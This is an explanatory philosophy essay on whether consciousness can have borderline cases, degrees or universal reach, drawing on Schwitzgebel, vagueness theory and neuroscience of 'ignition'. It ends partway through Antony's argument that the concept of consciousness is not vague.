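# Indeterminate Consciousness and the Claim That Every System Might Be Sentient

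## What it means to call consciousness indeterminate, universal or relative

A being is phenomenally conscious, or conscious for short, when there is something it is like to be that being. Most people believe that dogs and octopuses are conscious and that tables are not, but are unsure about slugs and fetuses. The usual explanation is that a slug either has experiences or has none, and nobody has yet found out which. Some philosophers instead hold that for certain systems there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious. Others think that everything is conscious to some degree, including slugs and tables, and still others that calling a system sentient describes the observer as much as the system. All of these views challenge the usual division between conscious beings and everything else, so people easily confuse them, but an argument for one is seldom an argument for another.

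### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, applies the phrase "something it is like", which Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974, to states as well as beings, so a state such as pain is conscious if it feels some way to be in it. The phrase helps only those who already partly understand it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, therefore defines consciousness by example. His positive examples include the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the experience of imagining someone singing "Happy Birthday", the fear that follows a near-accident on the road, and the dread in a bad dream. His negative examples are things that go on in a person without being experienced, such as the growth of fingernails, the absorption of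 fats in the gut, and the standing disposition to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

He stops at examples because they leave open whether snails are conscious. A definition could settle the question in advance, since snails would count as conscious if the word meant "sensitive to stimuli" and as unconscious if it meant "able to report on one's own states by sophisticated introspection".

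Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and valence is that felt goodness or badness. A toothache has negative valence, while the sight of a grey wall may have none. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, uses "sentience" more broadly, for any phenomenal consciousness, following the guidelines of the journal *Animal Sentience*.

The difference matters in ethics. A being has moral status when it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it or owe it something. Sentientism is the view that some form of consciousness is necessary and sufficient for moral status. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, adopt Chalmers's distinction between broad sentientism, on which any consciousness is enough, and narrow sentientism, on which a being needs experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. A "philosophical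 Vulcan", an imagined creature that consciously thinks and pursues goals but never feels good or bad, has moral status on the broad view but not on the narrow one. The same would be true of an electron if it had some minimal experience that was neither pleasant nor painful.

### What consciousness might be

Physicalists (Chalmers calls them materialists) hold that consciousness is a physical process. Chalmers sorts them partly by how they respond to the idea of a zombie, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Type-A physicalists reply that, on reflection, nobody can coherently conceive of a zombie, and that once we have all the physical and functional facts about a person, no further fact about consciousness is left to explain.

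Type-B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They usually compare consciousness to water. The concepts of water and H2O differ, yet chemists discovered that both refer to the same stuff. Similarly, consciousness may be a physical state even though nobody can see this from the physical description alone. Chalmers objects that the comparison fails because a perfect reasoner with a complete physical description of the world could work out that water is H2O, whereas type-B physicalists must accept the identity of consciousness with a brain state as a brute principle. Nevertheless, most physicalists are type-B, according to Yetter-Chappell's *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*.

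Functionalists define mental states by what they do. To them, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that draws attention, causes withdrawal and leads to later avoidance. Its physical makeup matters only through its effects, though those effects may depend on very fine details of the nervous system.

Illusionists go further. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) denies that experiences have "phenomenal properties", meaning irreducibly subjective qualities that only the subject can access. On his account, we believe in such qualities because the brain misrepresents its own reactions when it monitors them. He insists that he is not denying consciousness or pain, just as biologists who gave up the vital force did not deny that organisms are alive. Galen Strawson reads the view as denying both, which would mean that there is no suffering in the world. Schwitzgebel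 defined consciousness by example partly in answer to Frankish. His definition includes no claim that experiences are private, non-physical or infallibly known, and he invites illusionists to accept that consciousness in this modest sense exists.

### Vagueness, with and without a hidden line

Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as a clear case of a bald man and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear case of a man who is not bald. Between them are borderline cases, men to whom the word "bald" neither determinately applies nor determinately fails to apply. A word is vague when it has such cases. "Bald" shows boundary indeterminacy, because it is indeterminate where on the continuum of number of hairs baldness begins.

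Vague words give rise to a puzzle that historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry sets out a version for baldness that runs by mathematical induction:

1. A man with 1 hair on his head is bald.
2. Whatever the number n, if n hairs leave a man bald, then n + 1 hairs leave him bald too.
3. Therefore, every number n is such that a man with n hairs is bald.

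The conclusion is false and the reasoning looks valid, so the natural claim to reject is that one more hair never makes a difference. In standard logic, however, rejecting it means accepting that for some exact number n, a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 hairs is not, which hardly anyone believes either.

Epistemicists believe that a vague word such as "bald" has a sharp boundary, and that its vagueness is our ignorance of where the boundary lies. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, holds that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers use the word, which nobody can survey. He adds that a correct verdict on a case right next to the boundary would be correct by luck and so would not be knowledge. The view is attractive because it keeps classical logic, in which every statement is true or false. But it requires us to accept a threshold that we cannot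 know, fixed by facts about usage that we cannot fully know, through a rule that seems equally unknowable.

Most theorists instead locate vagueness in meaning and say that there is no fact of the matter about which hair is decisive. Supervaluationists, for example, count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "He is bald or he is not bald" is then true of a borderline man, even though neither half is true. This view also has a drawback, because supervaluationists must affirm that some number of hairs marks the end of baldness while denying, of each number in the borderline zone, that it is the one. A zone of borderline cases doesn't completely remove the original difficulty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry points out that it is just as unclear where twilight begins as where day ends, so "borderline case" seems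 to have borderline cases of its own.

We can ask about consciousness without settling this dispute. Schwitzgebel (2023), who thinks that consciousness is vague, suggests in *Borderline consciousness* that readers who believe in sharp but hidden boundaries can ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the ground state". The ground state is the lowest orbital of an electron in a hydrogen atom, which (superposition aside) the electron either occupies or does not. Epistemicists will also want to distinguish the two terms, whatever the right account of "green" is.

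### Five claims about a garden snail

The brown garden snail has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system, far fewer than an ant. It finds its way mostly by smell and touch, and its eyes seem to register light and dark but no shapes. It can learn to avoid a food that it has met together with something noxious, sometimes after a single trial; it heads for higher ground when water surrounds it; and its courtship takes hours, in the course of which each partner tries to shoot a dart of calcium and mucus into the other. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, set out these facts and concluded that "yes", "no" and a refusal to answer either way all remain plausible replies to his title. There are at least five things one might assert about the animal:

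- Uncertainty: we do not know whether the snail is conscious.
- Indeterminacy: there is no fact of the matter whether the snail is conscious.
- Degree: the snail is conscious, but less so than we are.
- Universality: the snail is conscious because everything is.
- Observer-relativity: the snail is conscious relative to one way of describing it, and not by itself.

Calling consciousness uncertain describes only what we know about it. Suppose one of two identical twins has committed a murder and the detectives cannot tell which. There is still a fact about who did it. The murder does not come in degrees, not everybody committed it, and no choice of description makes one twin the killer. So uncertainty entails none of the other four claims. In the snail's case, some of the missing information is ordinary biology. Schwitzgebel could find no good estimates of how densely the clumps of its nervous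 system connect with one another. Other obstacles may be permanent. A theory of consciousness has to start from a disputed assumption about how widespread consciousness is, and its evidence comes from the introspection and verbal reports of a single species. But *The Light & the Room*, by Lee, points out that a fact we cannot know is still a fact.

Something can be indeterminate without being a matter of degree, universal or relative. Lee uses "scientist" as an example of a vague word that does not admit of degrees. A laboratory assistant may have half the training of a scientist and do half the work. We can know her whole career and still not know whether she is a scientist, but only because there is no fact of the matter. She is not "less scientist" than her supervisor, plenty of people are clearly not scientists, and her case would still be indeterminate if all observers described her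 alike. The claim that it is indeterminate whether the snail is conscious is of this sort. Indeterminacy is one of four possible answers to the question of what is conscious. The others are that nothing is, that everything is, or that a perfectly sharp line divides the conscious from the nonconscious, a view called saltation.

A question can also lack a definite answer because its key word could refer to any of several properties. Schwitzgebel imagines his Australian niece asking him whether a centre-right, free-market politician is a "liberal". Learning more about the politician won't settle the question until they agree on what they mean by the word. If "conscious" could likewise refer to any of several properties, it would have kind indeterminacy, which doesn't require a continuum.

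The claim people most often confuse with indeterminacy is that consciousness comes in degrees. A brick has more mass than a feather, but both determinately have some. A particle of light has none, and what a scale reads doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Schwitzgebel makes the same point with money: someone whose entire fortune is a nickel still has money, so if snail consciousness is a nickel beside our millions, the snail is still conscious. Peter Godfrey-Smith writes in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) that if experience arose gradually, there must have been stages when it was "partly present, partly absent". That could describe either a faint experience or a case in which nothing settles whether there was an experience.

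Another dispute is whether consciousness has degrees at all. Trees vary in height and age without one being more of a tree than another, and experiences might likewise vary in intensity or complexity while consciousness itself stayed all-or-nothing. In 2020 Lee advised against talk of degrees until someone could say what it meant. He is more favourable in his later *Degrees of Consciousness*, where he argues that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories entail that it does.

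A property can be universal without being indeterminate or relative. Everything is identical to itself, for example, but self-identity has no borderline cases, does not come in degrees, and does not depend on an observer. Panpsychism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and found throughout the physical world, does not by itself imply that the snail is conscious. Panpsychists agree that the most basic physical things and human beings are conscious, but Roelofs and Kuske report that they disagree about rocks, plants and animals. Only universalism, the strongest version of panpsychism, holds that every object and every collection of objects is conscious, including the snail, its shell, and the pair consisting of the snail and the moon.

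The letters "gift" mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German one, and they mean neither apart from any reader or convention. Yet each meaning is definite, does not come in degrees, and can be looked up by anyone, and most strings of letters have neither meaning. To say that the snail's consciousness is observer-relative would be to make a similar claim. Someone might argue that if consciousness consists in carrying out a certain computation, and a nervous system carries out a computation only under an interpretation (a mapping from its physical states to the states of the computation), then the snail is conscious only under an interpretation.

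Type-A physicalism alone does not imply that consciousness is relative. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes how thinkers such as Daniel Dennett and Marvin Minsky object to the question "What's the probability that insects are conscious?" because they think it retains a dualist assumption that consciousness is something more than the functions that brains perform. Someone who shares this objection can still hold that snails either perform the relevant functions or do not, regardless of who is observing them. The relativist needs the further premise that no description of the functions is better than its rivals. A relative term can also still be vague. Whether a man is tall depends on the comparison class, but even once we fix the class as eighteenth-century Frenchmen, some men are borderline tall.

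How we could settle whether the snail is conscious depends on which of these claims is true. If we are only uncertain, new evidence could help, just as some hopeless cases became soluble once detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. If the snail's consciousness is indeterminate, even a full map of its neural connections would only describe the borderline case more exactly, in the same way that counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald. If the snail's consciousness is relative to a description, we have to choose a description, and we cannot make that choice by collecting more data about snails.

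Degrees of belief may also combine differently when they come from vagueness rather than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a fifty per cent chance that a snail is conscious and, independently, a fifty per cent chance that a crab is should think there is a twenty-five per cent chance that both are. Stephen Schiffer denies that this calculation applies to vagueness. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, then on Schiffer's view we should be as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old. Fifty per cent confidence can therefore reflect either ordinary uncertainty or vagueness, and only ordinary uncertainty is a reason to look for evidence.

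We can also wrongly decide that a question has no answer and stop looking for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Similarly, our failure so far to find out whether snails are conscious is poor evidence that the question has no answer. Anyone who believes in borderline consciousness needs an argument that does not start from our ignorance.

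## The argument that consciousness has borderline cases

Schwitzgebel has such an argument, which starts from the physical processes on which consciousness seems to depend. In outline:

1. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a perfectly sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases.
2. Something is conscious.
3. Not everything is conscious.
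4. No perfectly sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest.
5. Therefore, some systems are borderline cases.

A system counts as conscious here if it is sometimes in a determinately conscious state, so a person in dreamless sleep still qualifies. A borderline system is sometimes in a borderline state but never in a determinately conscious one. The argument is valid, and premise 1 is hard to fault as long as systems differ from one another by small steps. In a world that contained only people and pebbles, nothing would be borderline even if the word "conscious" were vague. Our world contains such steps, for example between a fertilised egg and a newborn child. The dispute is therefore about premises 2, 3 and 4.

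Schwitzgebel addresses the argument to naturalists, who think consciousness arises from biological or functional processes. He concedes that philosophers who find borderline consciousness inconceivable may treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to give up naturalism.

### Why most panpsychists and eliminativists face the same choice

Eliminativists, who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, reject premise 2, and some panpsychists reject premise 3. Schwitzgebel argues that most people who hold these positions still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. He also finds both positions highly counterintuitive, but he doesn't rely on this, because he believes something radically contrary to common sense must be true of consciousness.

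If a panpsychist believes that every electron is conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles, is conscious too. Universalists say yes, so they don't need a boundary between conscious and nonconscious combinations. All other panpsychists do, and that boundary is either sharp or vague. Even Luke Roelofs, who accepts universalism, reserves the term "intelligent subject" for roughly the things that most of us would call conscious, and acknowledges that the term is vague.

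Schwitzgebel offers eliminativists the term "quasi-consciousness". It refers to whatever scientifically respectable property the standard examples of conscious states have and the standard examples of nonconscious states lack. If several properties fit, it refers to the one most useful to science. Some systems have this property and others lack it, so the eliminativist must say whether the line between them is sharp.

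An eliminativist can easily accept that quasi-consciousness has borderline cases, since few people expect a functional property to have perfectly sharp boundaries. Accepting this does not commit her to the claim that the richer property she rejects could also have borderline cases. But Schwitzgebel needs only the first claim, because he asks eliminativists to read "conscious" as "quasi-conscious" throughout his argument.

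### Why naturalists should expect a blurred boundary

Premise 4 needs the most defence. Schwitzgebel claims that almost every naturalistic theory gives consciousness a graded basis, like the number of hairs in the case of baldness. (Integrated information theory, which has sharp boundaries built into its axioms, is an exception.)

His main example is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988 and which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed into a theory of the brain. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without consciousness and compete for access to a workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of these processes, so the person can report it, remember it and plan around it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares the workspace to a small lit stage with the specialised processes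 as its audience. If a car horn sounds in the distance while you are absorbed in a book, your auditory system may register it without you consciously hearing it. Once you attend to the sound, it enters the workspace, and according to the theory, your experience of the sound consists in this.

Some critics think global workspace theory explains only how information becomes available for use, not why having it feels like anything. If they are right, the boundary of the workspace need not be the boundary of consciousness. Supporters reply that this availability is central to what we mean in practice by conscious experience.

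Suppose the theory is true, and that a system with a workspace of size X is determinately conscious while one with a workspace of size X − 1000 is determinately not. Schwitzgebel suggests that we could then study how systems of size X − 360 and X − 742 work and gradually get used to thinking of them as borderline. Someone who believes in a sharp line must instead place it at one of the thousand steps. If that step is from X − 501 to X − 500, a system of size X − 501 has no experience at all, although it shares information among its parts almost exactly as well as the conscious system of size X − 500.

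The same question arises for other theories. Dennett compares consciousness to fame. On his account, a brain process is conscious if enough other processes respond to it, but he doesn't specify exactly how much response is enough or how long it must last. Other theorists look for consciousness in animals that can learn in certain ways, such as by connecting two stimuli separated in time, and animals differ in how long a gap they can bridge. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious when the creature represents itself as being in that state, and creatures do this with varying sophistication.

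According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), global workspace theorists have no principled formal way to determine whether an arbitrary system has a workspace, or to say precisely what counts as broadcasting. Even two neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace meet the theory's functional criteria. This doesn't prove that the boundary is blurred, since someone may yet supply an exact definition. But even that would not by itself give us reason to believe that experience begins exactly where the definition starts to apply.

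A graded basis for consciousness also does not guarantee borderline cases. A property can come in degrees and still begin at a sharp line, as mass does. Or a gradual change in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another, as when water cools steadily and then freezes. Defenders of a sharp line can appeal to either possibility.

### Could consciousness switch on like freezing water?

Schwitzgebel describes a Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View, on which the workspace grows without any experience until one last neural connection brings consciousness all at once. He points out that ordinary phase transitions are not that sharp. Water takes time to freeze, and a close look at a wooden beam snapping under a load reveals intermediate stages. Apart from quantum jumps, a transition with no intermediate stage, even for a millisecond, would have to be sharper than the physical processes that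 produce it.

He then presents a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. You can cut a block out of it, for example, or rest a coin on it. If consciousness arrived in the same way, memory, attention, planning and brain activity should change suddenly and together whenever it appeared. Waking up does change many of these at once, but it is not the start of consciousness, because people also have experiences while dreaming. They report dreams from non-REM sleep as well as from REM sleep, when dreams are longest and most complex. People under general anaesthesia sometimes have experiences, and different brain networks can go through the transition at different times. Nobody has found a moment in the development of a fetus or infant when everything changes together, and even birth takes time. Animals' capacities also lie roughly on a continuum rather than dividing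 them into two groups.

A defender of a sharp line can reply that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates consciousness from the processes that were supposed to explain it, and from the behaviour and brain activity that are our evidence for it. The reply also seems to leave consciousness with almost no effects.

The last objection works only if the change in consciousness at the line is large. Consciousness could have great effects in a system of size X even if the difference between X − 501 and X − 500 had very small effects. A defender might therefore say that consciousness happens to be the property "having a workspace of at least X − 500", one of many precise properties. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then have no reason to care about this property more than about those with slightly different thresholds. The line would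 also resemble the hidden line that epistemicists posit for baldness, so consciousness would again be like "bald" rather than "in the ground state".

### How sudden is the change in the human brain?

Dehaene believes that information enters the human workspace abruptly, in an event he calls ignition. He reviewed the evidence in *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (2026), a lecture at the Collège de France. In a 2007 experiment by Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds and a mask followed after a variable delay. As the delay grew from 16 to 100 milliseconds, early brain activity increased steadily, but a later wave, about 370 milliseconds after the digit, increased abruptly. The share of digits that people reported seeing also increased abruptly.

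However, an abrupt rise in an average does not show that there are two separate states, because the response on every trial might grow steeply but smoothly. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, realised that the variation between trials could distinguish these possibilities. If there is a real jump, a sound close to the hearing threshold should produce a strong response on some trials and a weak one on others. When a proportion p of the responses are strong, and the average strong response exceeds the average weak one by D, this mixture adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. That amount is greatest when p is one half, so the variation should peak near the threshold if there is a jump, but not if the response grows smoothly.

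Twenty people listened to vowels in noise while researchers recorded their brain activity through the scalp. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, the variation in this activity peaked near the threshold, even in a session where participants worked on unrelated tasks and did not have to respond to the vowels. In the session where they rated how audible each vowel was, their ratings near the threshold also fell into two clusters, one around zero and the other above the middle of the scale.

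This is strong evidence for a jump of some kind, but the jump may be in a judgement rather than in an experience. In research summarised by Université Grenoble Alpes, François Stockart and colleagues recorded from inside the brains of 29 people with epilepsy. They found that the brain gradually accumulates visual evidence up to a threshold even when nobody asks for a response. A listener who reports nothing may still have silently decided whether there was a sound. Dehaene himself suggests that ignition may be the all-or-none conclusion of the brain's weighing of evidence. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 articles, also points out that experiments without reports exclude outward responses but not private judgements. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is central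 to Dehaene's theory, is part of the basis of conscious perception.

The jump is also not perfectly clean. In another experiment that Dehaene discussed, people judged the orientation of a briefly flashed grid, and they were right 58 per cent of the time even when they reported not seeing it. Unseen grids went through virtually all the same stages of processing in the brain as seen ones, but with weaker and shorter activity. Late patterns of activity lasted about 288 milliseconds on unseen trials and 447 on seen ones. Dehaene concluded that an all-or-none separation between conscious and nonconscious trials is "true only in first approximation", and he now describes ignition as a fast divergence between two courses of brain activity. More recent recordings fit this description. In 2025 Fang and colleagues compared seen and unseen images of similar contrast and found that activity in the thalamus,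 deep in the brain, diverged suddenly after about 200 milliseconds, though even a fast divergence takes some time.

Another result from 2025 raises doubts about whether ignition accompanies every change in experience. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people clearly visible images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex both when an image appeared and when it vanished. The researchers found strong responses when images appeared, but in their main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. They did not test how sharp the threshold of perception is, because every image was far above it. But if people's experience changed when the image vanished and no ignition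 occurred, the sharpness of ignition is weaker evidence about the sharpness of consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a 2026 plan for experiments on monkeys and mice, includes no strong prediction about what happens when the stimulus disappears, because it is unclear whether the animals will still be seeing it by then.

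Some experiments suggest that awareness is gradual, but they also need careful interpretation. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, asked people to identify a letter and then to say whether a scene behind it was indoors or outdoors and how clearly they had seen it. When the letter task was hard, clarity ratings rose more gradually with the contrast of the scene, and a measure of the rise's width increased from 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points of contrast. But an average can rise gradually because the threshold varies from trial to trial. A person who has "a brief glimpse" of a scene also has an experience of it, however unclear. Some workspace theorists explain such ratings by saying that certain features of a stimulus, such as its colour, reach consciousness while others do not. It does not follow in any of these cases that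 there was no fact about whether the person had an experience.

Evidence published since Schwitzgebel wrote makes the onset of sleep look more sudden than older definitions suggested. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, published in 2025, describes a tipping point after which the brain moves rapidly from a stable waking state to a stable sleeping one. The tipping point does not match the traditional stages of sleep and can come while a person still counts as awake by the usual criteria. But the onset of sleep is not the end of consciousness, since sleepers dream, and even a rapid transition passes through intermediate states.

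Schwitzgebel can accept all the evidence for ignition, because he doesn't deny that sudden transitions are typical. A defender of a perfectly sharp line has to show that borderline cases never occur, and no number of typical jumps can show that. The experiments also compare different states of brains that already have a working workspace, so they don't show how large or well connected a workspace must be for its ignition to count as consciousness. According to research that Dehaene presented, five-month-old infants already show a late, abrupt response to faces, but it takes about three times as long as in adults. We could therefore find ignition that gets slightly weaker and slower as systems get smaller, and still not know where consciousness begins.

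### A single speck of experience

The other way to get a sharp line from a graded basis is to say that consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, extending his comparison with money. A single penny is still money, although it buys almost nothing. We can imagine a visual field that shrinks to a tiny grey dot and then disappears. A creature whose whole experience was such a dot would be conscious, but it might behave almost like a creature with no experience, so we would not expect to see a dramatic change at the line.

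Defenders of the luminous penny view have difficulty saying which animal has only a minimal amount of consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience at all, that experience presumably contains more than a dot. It would also be odd for a lizard to be conscious without any visual experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, whose senses are simpler but still far from minimal. Chalmers extended this reasoning to the thermostat, which registers only whether the temperature is too low. Defenders of the view must either go nearly that far, which brings them close to panpsychism, or claim that some animal has rich senses and almost no experience.

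Schwitzgebel raises the same problem for theories on which consciousness requires self-representation. We would need a creature with exactly one self-representation of the simplest kind, perhaps "I exist", and it is hard to think of one. People who are waking up do not obviously pass through such a state either, since their brain activity is already complex.

This argument assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses. But some people judged grids they didn't report seeing correctly more often than chance, which shows that some sensory information can guide a choice without any reported experience. So an animal might process a lot of sensory information while experiencing very little. Anyone who believes in the luminous penny still has to explain why, as brains grew more complex, the first experience should have been a dot rather than something richer that emerged gradually.

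In a footnote, Schwitzgebel mentions a compromise he credits to Henry Shevlin, that consciousness might begin with a modest amount, say a dollar and a half. He thinks this view inherits the difficulties of both the phase transition and the penny, though perhaps in reduced form. Current measurements could easily miss a modest jump, and a modest first experience need not belong to a creature with minimal senses, so the compromise is harder to refute than either of the other views. But naturalists have no positive reason to believe it. Even a modest amount would have to arrive in a single step, at a point that nothing in the underlying processes marks out.

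### Where borderline cases might occur

Schwitzgebel argues that borderline consciousness probably occurs somewhere, and that we should expect it wherever small steps lead from a nonconscious state to a conscious one. He does not commit to any particular example. Which animals are borderline depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If consciousness requires sophisticated self-representation, the borderline animals might be social mammals and birds. If it requires the kind of flexible learning that bees show and sea hares apparently do not, they might be land snails and slugs.

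A human fetus would pass through a borderline period if a fertilised egg is not conscious, a newborn is, and no sudden change separates them. Adults might enter borderline states on the way into or out of dreamless sleep, anaesthesia or a coma. When these periods occur and how long they last would depend on which theory of consciousness is correct.

A person who is clearly conscious might also have particular states that are borderline. When an image is followed by a mask, most people consciously see the image if it appears for 200 milliseconds but not if it appears for 30, and at durations in between they are often unsure. They may be unsure about a definite experience, or the experience itself may be borderline. Similar doubts arise about the hum of a refrigerator that you are ignoring and the feeling of your feet in your shoes. Michael Tye once used a tone that fades slowly into silence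 to illustrate vague consciousness. He now rejects the example because he thinks the listener is conscious throughout and hears silence by the end, so only the content of the experience changes.

Artificial systems might provide clearer examples. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel argues that if AI systems can be conscious at all, borderline consciousness could be common among them. The human workspace may rarely allow intermediate cases, just as the rules and equipment of basketball rarely leave any doubt about whether the ball went through the hoop. But engineers need not copy this design. A robot might send information about movement to one group of processes and information about speech to another, with only limited connections between the two groups. A piece of information might then reach most of the system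 but not all of it, or the parts might share just enough information to make it indeterminate whether the system has a workspace.

Computers operate in discrete steps, but that doesn't create a sharp boundary between conscious and nonconscious computers, just as baldness doesn't have one even though hairs come in whole numbers. Engineers could, however, build systems that make information available either everywhere or nowhere. Whether borderline cases would be common therefore depends on which designs people choose and on whether something like the workspace theory is true.

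### Neither one subject nor none

If it is indeterminate whether a system is conscious, it should also be indeterminate whether it contains a conscious subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, define a subject as a bundle of experiences that all occur together for someone, such as the warmth of a cup of tea, the taste of a cake and a memory of childhood. They imagine a system that starts without a brain and gains one in tiny steps. If the system is not a subject at the start but becomes one later, either a subject appears at an exact moment or, for a while, the number of subjects is neither determinately zero nor determinately one.

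Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an indeterminate number of subjects from an intermediate one. Suppose a workspace of size 1000 produces no subject and one of size 2000 produces exactly one. If the number rises linearly between those sizes, a workspace of size 1500 produces exactly half a subject, which is an intermediate but determinate number. Alternatively, the number may be indeterminate, with no fact about whether a workspace of that size produces one subject or none. They admit it is not obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, and they defend only the weaker claim that the number need not always be a determinate whole number.

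They apply the same reasoning to larger numbers, describing a conscious AI that consists of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on the surface of a planet, each with its own processors. The whole system is plausibly one subject if the connections are dense enough, and 201 subjects if they are sparse, or 200 if the computer in orbit is not conscious by itself. Engineers could move between these arrangements in small steps, and at some point the number of subjects would be unclear. Saying that there were 101 would be misleading, because the system would not resemble 101 separate people.

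Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to the reply that we can always count subjects exactly if we allow them to overlap. Suppose two alien brains share a million experiences, but one also sees a green dot and the other a red dot. We could count two subjects, just as two sets that differ in a single member are two sets, but the pair would think and act almost exactly like one subject. Counting this way also doesn't help with a system between zero subjects and one, where the experiences themselves are borderline.

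They also identify a more basic objection to indeterminate unity between experiences. If unity is fundamental, and nothing fundamental can be vague, then it cannot be indeterminate whether two experiences belong together. Naturalists can avoid this conclusion by denying that unity is fundamental and explaining it through connections in the brain, as Dennett would have done. Someone who accepts both premises can still believe that the number of subjects can fall between one and two, if unity comes in exact degrees.

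## The objection that borderline consciousness is inconceivable

Many philosophers accept that brains differ by small steps but still reject borderline consciousness, because they cannot conceive of it. We can imagine a snail that feels something and a snail that feels nothing. When we try to imagine a snail that is not determinately either, we picture either a faint experience or no experience. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares being conscious to a light being on, since a light may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all.

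The intuition that borderline consciousness is inconceivable doesn't rule out degrees of consciousness. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, cites John Searle's view that a system is either conscious or not, but that conscious systems can be more or less conscious, like a lamp with a dimmer. Simon agrees that experiences vary in intensity. Both deny only that a system can be somewhere between not conscious and minimally conscious.

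A dim light is still on, and faint experience is still experience, but it does not follow that there is always a fact about whether there is any experience. Similarly, if it is raining at all, it is raining, yet a heavy mist can be a borderline case of rain. A real lamp can also be neither clearly on nor clearly off. After you switch off an old-fashioned bulb, its filament glows less and less, with no clear moment when it stops.

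Besides the comparison with lamps, opponents of borderline consciousness appeal to what we can imagine. We can easily picture a man who is borderline bald, but we seem unable to picture a borderline case of consciousness. Michael Antony, Jonathan Simon and Michael Tye have each based an argument on this difference.

### Hazy experiences are still experiences

The obvious examples of borderline consciousness are really cases of determinate consciousness with unclear or indeterminate content. When you wake groggily, you may not know where you are or whether you are still dreaming, but it feels like something to be confused, so you are determinately conscious. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about imagining a speckled hen. You needn't imagine an exact number of speckles, but you determinately have the experience of imagining a hen. Simon adds that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain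 or a tickle, but only if there is a sensation.

In the example of the fading tone that Tye formerly used, the listener is likewise conscious throughout, but we could still ask whether her experience of the tone itself is ever borderline. Simon replies that the case as described allows for an exact last moment at which she hears the tone, even if she cannot tell when it is.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) suggested a more promising case. During eye surgery under local anaesthetic, the reader heard the surgeon and the anaesthetist talking but did not take in what they said, and the experience came only in patches. The reader proposed that a little patchy experience might make someone borderline conscious, just as a few hairs might make someone borderline bald. Schwitzgebel disagreed, arguing that if there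 was determinately some experience, however little, the patient was determinately conscious. In his view, the only candidates for borderline consciousness would be moments when it was unsettled whether there was any experience, and there would be nothing determinate about those moments to remember.

Schwitzgebel therefore agrees with his opponents about what a borderline case would have to be. This makes his position clearer but harder to accept, because he cannot compare borderline consciousness to any familiar state.

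### Antony's missing scale

Antony starts from what it takes to understand a vague concept. To understand "bald", we must be able to imagine a row of people that runs from clearly bald to clearly not bald. Everyone in the row has a head and some quantity of hair, even if the quantity is zero, and the borderline cases come about because this quantity changes gradually. Antony argues that we cannot imagine any such row for "conscious state":

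1. Anyone who fully understands a vague concept can conceive of a series of cases that leads from clear instances through borderline cases to clear non-instances, with some shared feature varying along the way.
2. In the case of consciousness, some candidates for this feature, such as having a point of view, already imply consciousness. The nonconscious states in the series could not have them.
3. Other candidates are physical or functional, such as the size of a workspace. They do not belong to our present concept of consciousness, which is neutral between materialism, dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct) and idealism (the view that everything is ultimately mental).
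4. No other candidate works.
5. Therefore, our concept of a conscious state is not vague.

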